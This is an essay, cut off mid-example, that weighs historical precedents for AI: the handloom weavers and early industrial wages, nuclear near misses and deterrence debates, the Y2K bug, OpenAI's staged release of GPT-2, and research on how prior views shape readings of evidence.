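The cotton trade went through both a good and a bad version of automation within fifty years. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300. The flood of cheap yarn needed weavers, and since weaving was easy to learn and people could do it at home, many former spinners took it up. (Schneider's research on women who lost spinning work suggests that many others did not find anything as good.)

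Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that the weavers' high pay helped end their prosperity by encouraging inventors to develop a machine to replace them. The early power looms were not very good, and nobody would have found them worth using if weavers' pay had stayed low. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of British cotton cloth made on power looms rose from 5 to 95 percent.

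Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures for employment in the cotton industry, in thousands of people:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers, spinning and weaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108 | 60 | 168 |
| 1806 | 184 | 90 | 274 |
| 1820 | 240 | 126 | 366 |
| 1831 | 240 | 187 | 427 |
| 1839 | 135 | 259 | 394 |
| 1847 | 53 | 277 | 330 |
| 1862 | 3 | 452 | 455 |

Most of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay came early, when it fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food in the years around 1800 and 103 pounds in the years around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers were said to work four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s many were working six, for fourteen to sixteen hours a day.

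Handloom weavers had few other jobs to turn to. Many disliked factory discipline, but the factories also had very few places for them, since only about 11,000 people worked in factory weaving in 1820. Spinning was already mechanised, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. The mills also preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily.

The end of the war with France and overcrowding in the trade probably did more than the power loom to lower weavers' pay before 1820. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* attributes the fall to the power loom, but the dates don't fit this very well. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, against 240,000 handloom weavers. A weaver's family near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814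 but only 27 in 1816, when the war had just ended and machines still made roughly a twentieth of the cloth. There were also 30 percent more weavers in 1820 than in 1806.

The evidence that the power loom lowered weavers' earnings is much stronger after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of these looms. Allen dates the collapse in earnings to the 1820s. He estimates a weaver's pay by subtracting the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's expenses from the price of a piece of cloth. On these figures, good weavers earned much more than building labourers for about twenty years from the late 1790s. If his dates are right, the collapse coincided more closely with the spread of the power loom than Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures suggest.

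The table also shows how long new jobs took to replace the old ones, even in the industry that was automating. Total employment in cotton fell by almost a quarter between 1831 and 1847 and had passed its earlier peak by 1862. A weaver who was thirty in 1831 would have been sixty-one by then. Even for factory workers, real wages rose little between about 1820 and 1850.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages across the economy recovered when technology began to create new tasks. Railways and heavy industry created jobs that had not existed before, and manufacturers hired more staff for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. This shift began with the railways in the 1830s but was not widespread until after 1850. New tasks are hard to count, however, and their article gives examples rather than a yearly series to compare with wages.

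Even so, Allen has moved some way towards this view. In his article on the weavers he calls the displacement of workers an alternative to his earlier explanation of the lag. He also presumes that new, highly productive jobs were the immediate cause of the rise in wages from around the 1840s.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo came to believe that machines can hurt workers, though he had at first rejected the idea. John Barton put the argument to him in a letter in 1817, but Ricardo disagreed, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. According to Knowable Magazine, he now accepted that whatever raised a country's revenue might also "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer".

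Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined a committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. That August, troops in Manchester broke up a demonstration for political reform by perhaps 60,000 people, now known as the Peterloo Massacre. But nobody has found exactly when Ricardo changed his view, and several historians have noticed that his new chapter on machinery resembles Barton's argument. If the weavers did change his mind, they did so before power looms had replaced very many of them.

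It is also unclear how pessimistic Ricardo became. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues read him as saying in his 1821 chapter that higher productivity would eventually increase saving, and therefore demand for labour. On that reading, his view was closer to Allen's first explanation than to Acemoglu and Johnson's, though supporters of either can cite him.

### Steering the technology

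If displacement caused the lag, the effect of AI on wages depends on what people build it to do. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that companies will use it mainly to automate work and monitor employees, which could make it as bad for workers as the early factories, or worse. They do not think this is inevitable, because companies and governments can choose which kinds of technology to develop.

The economist David Autor wants AI to help people without long professional training do more expert work. In one study he cites, clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to obtain high-quality images. Simon Johnson compares this to the rise of nurse practitioners, who do some of the work doctors used to do. The IMF describes similar proposals for AI to help tailor teaching and treatment in ways that would require more teachers and doctors. Acemoglu and Johnson also want workers to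 have enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains.

The history of cotton suggests that it is hard to predict which inventions will help workers. Spinners rioted against the new machines in 1779, and they were right that the machines would destroy hand-spinning. But the same machines made weavers prosperous for a generation. A government trying to favour technologies that create work would probably have misjudged these machines, though it might still have done some good by helping the spinners.

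A deeper objection is that AI could do both the old tasks and the new ones. Schneider and Vipond say this is the central claim of people who think AI will cause permanent unemployment. Over the past two hundred years, new work has more than replaced the jobs that machines destroyed, but people had to do most of it because the machines could not. In an article for the IMF's magazine, the economics writer Niall Kishtainy doubts that machines will make people redundant. Drawing on work by the economist William Nordhaus, he argues that much of the economy is physical and that somebody still has to cut hair and comfort toddlers. This may be true for some time, but if large numbers of people who lose office jobs turn to work like hairdressing, wages there will suffer.

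### War, bread and population

In the third account, the lag was mostly bad luck. Britain was at war with France for most of the years between 1793 and 1815, and the war and bad harvests made grain expensive. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept food prices high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. The population was also growing faster than ever before, so more people were competing for food, housing and work.

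Farm workers' average daily pay roughly doubled between the 1780s and the 1810s, from 11.8 pence to 23.2 pence, but in this account prices rose by about as much and offset the increase. Crafts adds that technical progress was modest, which limited the growth of both wages and output.

War and tariffs explain only part of the timing. The war ended in 1815, but on Allen's figures real wages did not grow between then and 1830. Expensive food may well have made the lag worse, but wages began to rise steadily in the middle or late 1830s, while food was still expensive and about ten years before the Corn Laws ended.

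Population growth is a better explanation. When Allen ran his model without it, the lag almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many extra workers. But he points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. In his model, then, the lag required both a growing population and new technology. The population explanation is therefore partly a version of Allen's own, since either more workers or more productive ones can leave a country short of capital.

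Luck may help explain the rise in wages as well as the earlier lag. After 1870, cheap American grain arrived in Britain, and millions of people left for North America and Australasia, which reduced competition for work at home. Allen thinks these changes helped but were not decisive, because his model produces a large rise in wages without them.

If this account is right, AI has no particular tendency to hold wages back, and governments have no reason to slow or redirect it to protect wages. They should instead try to keep essentials affordable and avoid wars. Most rich countries now have slow population growth, and their citizens spend a much smaller share of their income on food than a weaver did, so the old misfortunes are unlikely to recur in the same form. However, bad luck may be harder to separate from the effects of technology this time. If data centres pushed up the price of electricity,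 for example, AI would lower workers' real wages even if no employer cut pay.

### Did unions, factory laws and the vote end the lag?

Many people who fear an unjust transition believe that wages rose because workers organised and won political rights, though the dates give only limited support to that explanation. If it is right, the lesson for AI is to strengthen workers now rather than wait decades.

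Parliament lifted its ban on trade unions in 1824, restricted strikes again the following year, and did not give unions a secure legal status until 1871. The Reform Act of 1832 gave Manchester and other industrial cities seats in Parliament, but most workers did not own enough property to vote. Many working men in the towns first gained the vote in 1867. The Factory Act of 1833 restricted child labour in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules.

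Real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, about thirty years before the reforms of 1867 and 1871, so those reforms can't have started the rise. The earlier reforms came soon enough to have done so, but they gave most workers little power over their pay. The 1833 Factory Act covered cotton mills, for example, but real wages there hardly grew for well over a decade afterwards.

Unions and votes may have mattered more later. Between 1860 and 1900, real wages grew by 1.61 percent a year and output per worker by 1.03 percent. Stronger bargaining could help explain why wages grew faster than output, though so could cheap grain. The reforms also affected things that wages don't measure, such as whether a seven-year-old worked in a mill. That is a good reason to want such laws, but it doesn't show that they ended the lag.

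Acemoglu and Johnson argue more carefully that workers needed both new tasks and more power for wages to rise. The timing fits new tasks better than more power, since the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and wages began to rise within about a decade. But the railways also fit the other explanations. They required enormous capital investment, which Allen's explanation depends on, and made food cheaper to transport. The timing alone therefore can't show which of the railways' effects raised wages.

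### Young workers in 2026

The three accounts predict different things for the early years of a new technology. Allen's model has only one kind of worker, so it predicts high profits, heavy investment and slow wage growth for workers in general. Under the displacement account, the effects should appear first among people whose tasks the machines can do. If only outside events matter, workers in jobs exposed to the technology should do about as well as similar workers in other jobs.

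*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This fits displacement better than the view that technology played no part, since a general downturn should not affect exposed jobs in particular. But it is not conclusive, because the result could look much the same if the industries with the most exposed jobs had hired too many people a few years earlier and then cut back.

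The gap isn't evidence for or against Allen's explanation, which concerns profits, investment and average pay. It is also too early to tell whether AI is creating tasks that will make up for the lost jobs. A similar study of hand-spinners in 1790 would have shown plenty of displacement but not the boom in weaving, and its readers could not have predicted what would happen to the weavers thirty years later.

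## Does a disaster that never came show safety or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but people disagree about how close any came and what stopped them. People also warned of serious harm from the year 2000 computer problem and from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back for most of 2019, and very little followed. In all three cases, the danger may have been small, precautions may have worked, or people may have been lucky.

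Near misses are events that could have ended in disaster but did not. People read them in opposite ways too, even though such events should help decide between these explanations.

### Two views of the bomb

Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the world would be safer if a few more countries slowly acquired the bomb. Seven had it at the time, counting India and Israel. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia, so they acted on scant information and blundered into the Crimean War. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make such carelessness too dangerous. The closer a country comes to winning a big war against a nuclear state, the more it risks its own destruction, so it has little reason to start one. He cited the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles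 in Cuba and the US Navy blockaded the island.

He thought the pessimists had the evidence backwards, and found it odd that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future". He still held this view in 2010, when he credited nuclear weapons with sixty-five years of peace, according to The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*.

In 1981 Waltz also attributed the peace to the world having only two great powers, each of which knew exactly whom to fear. Nobody could separate the two explanations then. The Soviet collapse in 1991 helped a little, because the major powers still did not fight one another directly afterwards. Other causes, such as the memory of two world wars, remain possible.

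The political scientist Scott Sagan debated Kenneth Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz held that "more may be better", while Sagan held that "more will be worse" because new nuclear states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons. Waltz reasons about each state as if one careful person ran it. Sagan looks at the armed forces that handle the weapons, and argues that they follow their own routines and have reasons to hide mistakes.

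In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested two theories of dangerous technology against the history of American nuclear forces. According to the optimistic theory, a well-run organisation with enough backup systems can make almost anything safe. According to the pessimistic one, the parts of a complicated system affect one another in ways nobody planned for, so a serious accident will happen eventually. No accidental nuclear war has occurred, which fits the optimistic theory. Sagan nevertheless concluded that individual common sense and luck often prevented disaster, both in the Cuban missile crisis and on other occasions.

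The blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That is true if a nuclear war would end civilisation. After a smaller nuclear war, Waltz could answer that deterrence had until then prevented a conventional world war, and the last such war killed more than 50 million people.

The small number of nuclear states can also be read both ways. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. Only nine have it today. People who distrust forecasts of disaster can cite his as one that didn't come true. But governments that shared his fear negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and if the treaty worked, he was right to give the warning. Limiting the number of nuclear states also didn't prevent an arms race.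 The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet, and still has about 12,000.

### A submarine near Cuba

*12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) includes the case of four submarines that the Soviet Union secretly sent to the Atlantic in October 1962. They arrived in the week the blockade began. By this account, all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow.

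The four Soviet submarines sent to Cuba in October 1962 each carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American warships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the message seems never to have reached the crew. The submarine's batteries were running down, the temperature on board had passed 45°C, and the crew could not tell whether a war had started. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team on board, later recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky lost his temper and told his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky calmed down after talking with the political officer and with Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and B-59 surfaced among the American ships.

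Orlov's account appeared about forty years later, and some of his fellow submariners doubted that Savitsky gave any such order. They also disagreed about whether a captain could fire without Moscow's permission.

Someone who agrees with Waltz can say that exhausted men who felt they were under attack still chose not to use a nuclear weapon, while someone who agrees with Sagan can say that Arkhipov might as easily have sailed on one of the other three submarines. If there was a 20 percent chance that Savitsky would have fired the nuclear torpedo, and a 50 percent chance that the Americans would then have responded with nuclear weapons, the incident carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war. The 20 and 50 percent figures are both guesses. A historian who discovered exactly what Savitsky said could improve the first, but the second depends on a decision that Kennedy never had to make.

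Accidents can also be read as evidence of either safety or luck. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. Drollette, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes an account in which one bomb parachuted into a tree, while the other hit the ground with the plane and sank under almost 20 feet of mud. Two years later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told officials that "by the slightest margin of chance" two wires had failed to cross, averting a nuclear explosion. An engineer might reply that the designers had put safety devices in the bomb for such a crash, and that one of them worked.

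Bennett, in a chapter for Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, counts thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation, and twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them, or might have considered it. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges "a great deal of debate" about which incidents belong on such lists. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), an earlier Chatham House report, observes that people in nuclear-armed countries tend to see the decades since 1945 as a vindication of deterrence, despite "a series of disturbing close calls".

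### What AI writers take from the nuclear record

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for successfully regulating a dangerous technology. The historian Röhrlich gives a less comforting account in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The agency opened in 1957, more than a decade after Hiroshima. President Eisenhower had proposed it partly to share civilian nuclear technology and to draw attention away from the military kind. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

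People use the comparison just as often to raise alarm. Hundreds of experts signed a statement in 2023 that put controlling AI on a level with preventing nuclear war. Röhrlich reports the usual objection that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do, while nothing comparable has shown that AI threatens human existence. But she thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the weapons from spreading.

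*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses both readings within a few lines. It cites the Cuban missile crisis to show how close the world came to nuclear war, then gives part of the credit for avoiding it to mutual assured destruction, the principle that any nuclear attack would bring a nuclear reply. It proposes a version for AI, in which a country that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

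Deterrence could have worked and still have come close to failing. A similar arrangement for AI would also have some near misses, and might have more of them. In Waltz's argument, the possibility of losing everything is enough to deter an attack, and a government at least knows when it is launching one. With AI, governments would have to judge whether a rival's data centre was about to produce something decisive, and they could easily be wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that the arrangement needs care, and they recommend agreeing on steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

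### What eighty quiet years say about the risk

We can learn something from the whole run of years without settling what happened on any submarine. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in every year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war is 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. So the world could have faced that risk every year since 1945 and still had a nearly even chance of avoiding nuclear war.

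| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

Dividing one estimate's figure in the middle column by another's gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Eighty quiet years are about 27 times as probable at a yearly risk of 1 percent as at 5 percent, so they are good evidence against 5 percent. But they are only about twice as probable at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent. A person who began by thinking those two equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. That is a weak preference between estimates that imply very different risks over the next 80 years.

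Counting near misses helps us estimate the risk less than one might hope. If each of Bennett's thirteen close calls with detonation had an even chance of ending in an explosion, the chance of escaping all thirteen would be about 1 in 8,000. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be about 25 percent. So either the escapes were extremely lucky or most of the calls were not that close. A longer list of harmless incidents shows that dangerous situations are more common than people thought, but it also suggests that each is less likely to end badly. An estimate of the risk therefore has to include both the number of incidents and the absence of an explosion.

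The formula assumes that the risk was the same every year, which is surely wrong. A 5 percent risk in each of ten crisis years and 0.2 percent in each of the other seventy would give a 52 percent chance of no war, slightly higher than a steady 1 percent would give. If the risk followed that pattern, the present is much safer than the average year. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the risk of war by accident has declined. A reply points out that American documents generally become public after 25 years but other countries are less open, so some close calls are probably still secret.

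The formula also assumes that one year's events don't affect the risk in later years. But Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963 because of the Cuban missile crisis, so that narrow escape may have made later ones less likely.

Finally, only survivors can study the record. If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, then any historian alive in 2026 would find that none had happened, whether the yearly risk had been 0.1 percent or 10 percent. On this view, the years without such a war are no evidence of how high the risk was. Others reply that survival is itself evidence of low risk, because it is more probable if the risk was low. Philosophers have not settled which view is right.

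Only survivors can look back on a clean record, but this is a smaller problem for nuclear war because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Suppose a war would kill 90 percent of the people who would otherwise have been there to look back. Across many possible histories, 89 percent of the people looking back would see a clean record if the yearly risk were 1 percent, and 14 percent would if it were 5 percent. The likelihood ratio favoring the lower risk drops from 27 to about 6, so the record still counts against the higher risk, though less than it seemed to. The problem would not be smaller for a technology that could kill everyone, as some people believe AI could.

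### Feeling safer after a narrow escape

Few people do this arithmetic. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager took the same shortcuts in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. People rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both quite differently from the manager whose mission failed.

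In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover day by day for payoffs, and gave them estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. Two groups received the same page of failure data, except that one group's copy ended with a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices.

Whether this was a mistake depends on what people already know. A homeowner who doesn't know how often the river floods learns something about the risk from ten years without a flood, but one who already knows the odds does not. The students had damage estimates, so they were closer to the homeowner who knows the odds.

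Homeowners show the same tendency. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who learned of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who heard about a hurricane that had narrowly missed and done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing, and than people who had heard about a near miss that left memorable damage. Harmless near misses made people more optimistic without changing their general willingness to take risks.

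The way people describe a near miss affects how cautious they are afterwards. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, explains that researchers distinguish between resilient near misses, in which good work prevented the accident, and vulnerable ones, in which luck did. The same event can be seen either way. People who think about the safety device that held in the Goldsboro crash will see a resilient near miss, while those who think about the wires will see a vulnerable one. People take fewer precautions after a near miss they see as resilient, but not after one they see as vulnerable. AIHA adds that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

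Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank and struck the shuttle on many flights. Because those flights came home safely, NASA managers came to treat the foam strikes as a maintenance problem rather than a danger. In 2003 a piece of foam broke open the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and all seven astronauts died.

None of this shows that Waltz is wrong. Imaginary hurricanes and rovers are a long way from nuclear command, and leaders did take new precautions after Cuba. But it does suggest discounting the comfort that people feel on looking back at an escape, since they tend to feel it even when luck did all the work. (Experts have their own uses for near misses, as Philip Tetlock found when he studied how they defend forecasts that failed.)

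### The bug that did not bite

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000 a computer might therefore read 00 as 1900, or calculate the age of a woman born in 1960 as minus 60. By the late 1990s many people expected failures in power, transport and banking at midnight on 31 December 1999, and a few expected civilisation to collapse.

Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on the Y2K problem, about $100 billion of it in the United States, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a Slate article from the time. The failures that followed were mostly comic, such as a $91,000 late fee charged to a New York man for a rented video, but some were more serious. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that stopped working for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital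 computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome, and nobody found the error until May.

The economist John Quiggin, who had been one of Australia's few public sceptics about the Y2K bug, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on it was wasted. His best evidence is that places that prepared little also avoided disaster. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A semi-official British body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, but Italy was fine, as were most of America's 23 million small businesses, many of which had done little to prepare.

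This puzzled programme managers too. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* quotes a banker who had helped coordinate the work as saying, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts".

Defenders of the repairs have several answers. The US government's council on the problem suggested that less advanced countries depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for Italy, and points out that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since the old programs were the ones with two-digit years. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* replies that Italian companies did not ignore the problem, even if their government was quiet about it, because the problem was global for big business. It adds that countries that started early helped those that started late. Small firms had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand during repairs.

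The point about help matters most because it affects what the comparison can show. When an American software company corrected a program, its Italian customers could get the correction too. Italy did little while other countries did a lot, so its experience does not show what would have happened if every country had done little. Quiggin objects that sharing cannot explain much if, as the official story had it, people needed to check vast numbers of separate devices one by one. That seems right about lifts and traffic lights, but less so about accounting software. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy and wait for others to do the work. A single country could have waited, but if every country had, none would have done the work.

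Quiggin also argues that the lack of serious failures in 2000 was predictable. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of all failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This argument has the same weakness as the one from eighty years of nuclear peace. If the expected number of such failures in 1999 was one, there was still a 37 percent chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 was about two. The absence of reported critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against a collapse of civilisation but could not rule out a few serious failures.

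On balance the bug was real, but the fears about it were badly exaggerated. More than 70 percent of American companies reported problems before the date arrived, and the public noticed almost none of them because staff corrected them quickly. Quiggin takes this as evidence for "fix on failure", which means repairing all but a few critical systems only after they go wrong. This would have been much cheaper, and Italy's experience suggests that it would usually have worked. It would not have worked for errors that went unnoticed, such as the one in Sheffield.

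Quiggin's explanation for the overspending may be his most useful point for people thinking about AI. Officials who recommended waiting stood to gain little if all went well and would be blamed if it did not, while those who recommended checking everything were safe either way, because they could attribute a quiet night to their own work. Quiggin recalled in *Y2K* that after the rollover "everyone claimed victory". The blog post *That was the Y2K that wasn’t* notes that people have used the outcome both to vindicate and to criticise the precautionary principle, the idea of guarding against serious harm before there is proof of it.

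### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and could continue almost any opening sentence in fluent English. At first OpenAI published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

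People who think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products cite the 2019 warnings about GPT-2 as a false alarm. In August of that year, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. No flood of machine-written propaganda followed that release or OpenAI's. Models far more capable than GPT-2 have since become free to download, and the warnings now seem overblown.

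Others cite the same months as an example of good practice. The delay did little harm, and outside researchers used the time to study the model's risks. A group at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write in support of their ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment, intended partly as practice for later models that might be more dangerous.

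GPT-2 offers a test that nuclear weapons do not, because OpenAI eventually released the model it feared. If the full model had been very dangerous, trouble should have followed in late 2019 or 2020. Nine months of preparation might have prevented some of it, but hardly all, since few websites were checking for machine-written text. The critics are therefore right that the model probably was not very dangerous, but that does not make the decision to delay wrong. If OpenAI thought in February that there was a 5 percent chance of serious misuse, waiting nine months was a small sacrifice for learning more. Even if that estimate was sound, serious misuse would most likely not have occurred.

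The time window also matters. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel from using its newer models. This was roughly the misuse it had feared in 2019, though it said the campaigns did not seem to have gained much of an audience from AI. A critic can cite the small audiences, while a defender can cite the campaigns themselves. OpenAI never said in 2019 how much misuse would have justified the delay, so there is no agreed figure to test either view against.

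## Do people's prior views decide which reading they take?

Most people who argue about nuclear weapons or AI had an opinion before they looked closely at the past. If that opinion decides how they interpret the past, historical examples will rarely change their minds. Yann LeCun, for example, changed his mind about why the Ottoman sultans had supposedly banned printing, but not about restricting AI. David Ricardo may be a counterexample, if the weavers' misfortunes did change his mind about machines.

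Psychologists and political scientists have found that prior views influence how people read evidence, but less than the best-known experiment suggests, and sometimes for good reasons. Most of this research is on subjects other than AI.

### Experts who were almost right

In 1998, the psychologist Philip Tetlock published two studies of how professional observers of world politics react to claims that history nearly went another way. In the first, the experts tended to reject such claims when they threatened the experts' own general theories. For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence is robust has a motive to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in war, because a near miss would make deterrence look less reliable.

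In the second study, Tetlock looked at experts whose forecasts had failed, and found that they tended to accept the idea that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. An expert who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Tetlock describes the two defences in his subtitle as "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Both were more common among experts who preferred simple and definite answers.

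In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock gives an example from the 1980s. American conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, while liberals worried that President Reagan was driving it back towards Stalinism. Neither group expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, Tetlock says, virtually everybody felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said they had won the Cold War by forcing the Soviets to transform.

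Experts' readings of close calls could also shape their theories. A historian who studied the Cuban crisis and concluded that war was never likely may trust deterrence for that reason. It is also reasonable to doubt a claim that conflicts with a well-supported theory. But an expert applies a double standard if he dismisses the near misses that threaten his theory and accepts, on similar evidence, the ones that rescue his forecast.

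### Two studies of the death penalty

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the most famous experiment on this question in 1979. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters swapped the two methods' results for half the students, so that neither conclusion was always paired with the better method.

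Students thought the study that agreed with them was better done and more convincing. Supporters' and opponents' ratings differed by around 2.5 points on a 17-point scale (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014, *Belief polarization is not always irrational*). After reading both studies, supporters said they believed more strongly in deterrence and opponents said they believed in it less, an effect psychologists call belief polarization.

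After reading only one study, however, the two groups generally moved in the same direction, though each group moved further when the study agreed with it. They moved in opposite directions overall only after reading both. A historical precedent with two readings resembles the pair of studies more than a single study. Someone who reads about printing learns about the cheap books and the religious wars together, and can treat one as the main lesson and the other as an exception.

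The experiment relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed, which people may not judge accurately, and it had no comparison group that read something else. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the procedure in 1993, many participants again said their views had hardened, but measurements of their attitudes before and after showed little sign of it. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao reported in 1996 that polarization was only one of several common responses to the mixed evidence.

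Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They randomly assigned the evidence each person saw, so they could compare people who started with similar opinions but read different evidence. People on both sides generally moved a little towards the evidence they read. The researchers found no sign that unwelcome evidence made people more confident in their original view.

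There is good support for the claim that people judge evidence more favorably when it fits their existing views, but not for the claim that mixed evidence usually pushes opposing views further apart. A pessimist about AI who reads a fair account of the gains from the Industrial Revolution will probably become slightly less pessimistic, and may still think the account has flaws.

### When the same evidence should push people apart

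Even when the same evidence moves people's views apart, they may be reasoning well. Jern and colleagues give the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes the opposite. They have seen the same board and agree about what good chess looks like, and neither has reasoned badly.

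A medical example shows that this can also happen with mixed evidence. A patient has one of four diseases, A1, A2, B1 or B2, and the treatment depends only on whether it is an A or a B. Two doctors have different expectations about which diseases are common:

| Disease | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 40% |
| A2 | 30% | 25% |
| B1 | 40% | 5% |
| B2 | 25% | 30% |

The first doctor thinks there is a 65 percent chance that the disease is a B, while the second thinks there is a 65 percent chance that it is an A. They then see two test results, one indicating A1 and the other B1, so at least one must be wrong. They agree that each test indicates the right disease 70 percent of the time and each wrong one 10 percent of the time.

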